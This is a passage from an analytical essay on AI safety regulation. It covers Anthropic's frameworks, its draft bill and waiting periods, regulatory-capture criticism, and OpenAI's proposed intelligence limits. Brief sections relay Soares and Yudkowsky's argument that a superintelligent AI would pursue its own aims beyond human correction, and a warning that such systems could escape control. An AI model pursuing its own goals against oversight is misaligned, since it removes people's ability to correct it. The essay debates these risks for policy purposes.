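Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example by supporting rules that keep out competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan an obvious case. He wrote on X that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

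The costs would take a larger share of smaller developers' revenue. Reviewing four risks twice a year as thoroughly as METR examined Anthropic would take about 216 person-weeks, or about $2.2 million if a week of an expert's time costs $10,000. That is 0.003% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, and 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. The developer's own tests and security would cost more than the reviews, and those costs would also matter most to companies near the threshold.

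Still, the June thresholds would exempt most of the companies Sacks has in mind. The November principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh. Anthropic has also raised its suggested revenue threshold, from about $100 million in its 2025 transparency proposal to five times that amount in June.

Sacks's argument that small companies could suffer indirectly is better than the one about fixed costs. Many of them build on open-weight models, and strict rules might lead Meta or Nvidia to stop releasing their strongest ones. These small companies might then have to buy access from Anthropic or OpenAI. The exemption for smaller developers also has a drawback, because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and modify.

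Other critics focus on Anthropic's position in the race. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that the company must keep its share of an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when his company was winning and preparing to sell shares, with reports of a potential market above $30 trillion. A rule that delays every developer equally tends to preserve their order, but a waiting period for much stronger models would hold back the leader first and could let a rival catch up.

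Karpf (2026) adds in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale. But the sale is a poor explanation for the proposals. Investors don't obviously want to hear that a government should be able to withdraw the company's main product, and Amodei asked for stricter rules in November, after the shares had begun trading. A reputation for safety may have helped to sell the shares, but it would have done so whether or not he was sincere.

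In September, Sacks raised a different objection, asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He told CBS News that safety was up to the developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Anthropic partly answered him by acting alone. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to safety and security. These steps slow Anthropic down, and by Amodei's account American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He describes the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

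Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, but of only 14 days rather than 90. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, presented the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. If a developer finishes a new model every six months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capability research about 8% of the time, while a 90-day wait would keep it out about half the time. The difference roughly measures how much safety Anthropic is willing to provide without a law that binds its rivals. This supports Amodei's argument for a law, but also gives reason not to trust voluntary promises, including Anthropic's.

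Anthropic's rivals supported the general direction. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours of the September essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also backed it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports endorsements from the four biggest AI developers within nine hours. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

This is good evidence that the plan doesn't favor Anthropic over its largest competitors. But it does little to answer the charge of regulatory capture, because all four companies would benefit from rules that kept out a fifth company. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, therefore supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Support from rivals didn't persuade everyone else, either. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception"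 outside Anthropic for the November proposals.

### The draft bill as evidence

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is better evidence of self-interest than the essays, because a lobbyist's text shows what a company is prepared to accept. Although Anthropic presented the draft as a version of the June framework, it was weaker in several places:

- Evaluators would only have to certify themselves, with no license and no official standards to meet. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.
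- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need a new act of Congress.
- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The government could block a model only over an imminent danger. That is close to the exception Anthropic had accepted in its July 2024 letter, so on this point the draft gave up most of what the June framework had added.

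Sacks's theory doesn't fit the draft well. A company trying to keep out small competitors would want expensive audits and strict licensing, but the draft would have made audits cheap. It would mainly have protected Anthropic from the government. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that a capricious administration had targeted, and quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone.

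After the June export control order, it was reasonable to fear that the government would abuse its power. But a bill written around that fear would also protect a reckless developer from a responsible government. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended a high standard of proof for halting a model because the power to do so could be abused, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it is needed. Mowshowitz replied that for such dangers a government must be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards.

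*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes, which Cimino said would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that the damage thresholds probably needed another look, and that the September ideas on pacing were too new for the draft. The November essay goes further than he did, but no one can tell which of the two represents Anthropic's real position until the company puts the essay's ideas into a bill.

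### Critics who think Anthropic understates the danger

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the framework's basic premise. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that developers grow a modern AI system more than they design it, and can't reliably choose what it will want. They conclude that a system far more intelligent than people would pursue its own aims, and that humanity would not get a second attempt. They want an international ban on building such a system.

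If Soares is right, the June texts greatly understate the danger. Anthropic's comparison with aircraft works only if inspectors can find a fault before it kills everyone and engineers can learn from crashes. Its proposed Agency could act only after someone had trained the model. Amodei accepts that AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, so he and Soares disagree partly about when that will happen. More fundamentally, they disagree about whether careful engineering can make such a system safe at all.

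Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Amodei's essays. He says they assert, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks they will be inadequate for much more capable ones. He also doubts the "race to the top", Amodei's idea that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt better practices. He thinks Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate" and that, by racing to stay ahead, it makes the others race too.

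In his January essay, Amodei warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. That is a fair criticism of some people, but it doesn't answer Soares, who gives ordinary arguments for his very high estimate of the risk.

The November commitments did not satisfy these critics. Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of ability, so the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

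### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI has also come to favor stricter rules. Its blueprint for a federal framework relied heavily on the government's own expertise, while Anthropic's June framework relied on private evaluators.

On November 30, the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. According to VandeHei and Allen, developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

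Altman and Brockman's limit is stricter than Anthropic's June framework in one important way, because the developer would have to show that the next step was safe, while under the framework the Agency would have to find a violation. It is closer to Amodei's fifth principle in November, which would also hold back a model until its safeguards had caught up. But the limit depends on comparing an AI system's intelligence with a person's, which is hard when a model can prove a famous theorem and still fail at ordinary work. Amodei's waiting period also needs a measure of progress, but once it begins, officials only have to count days.
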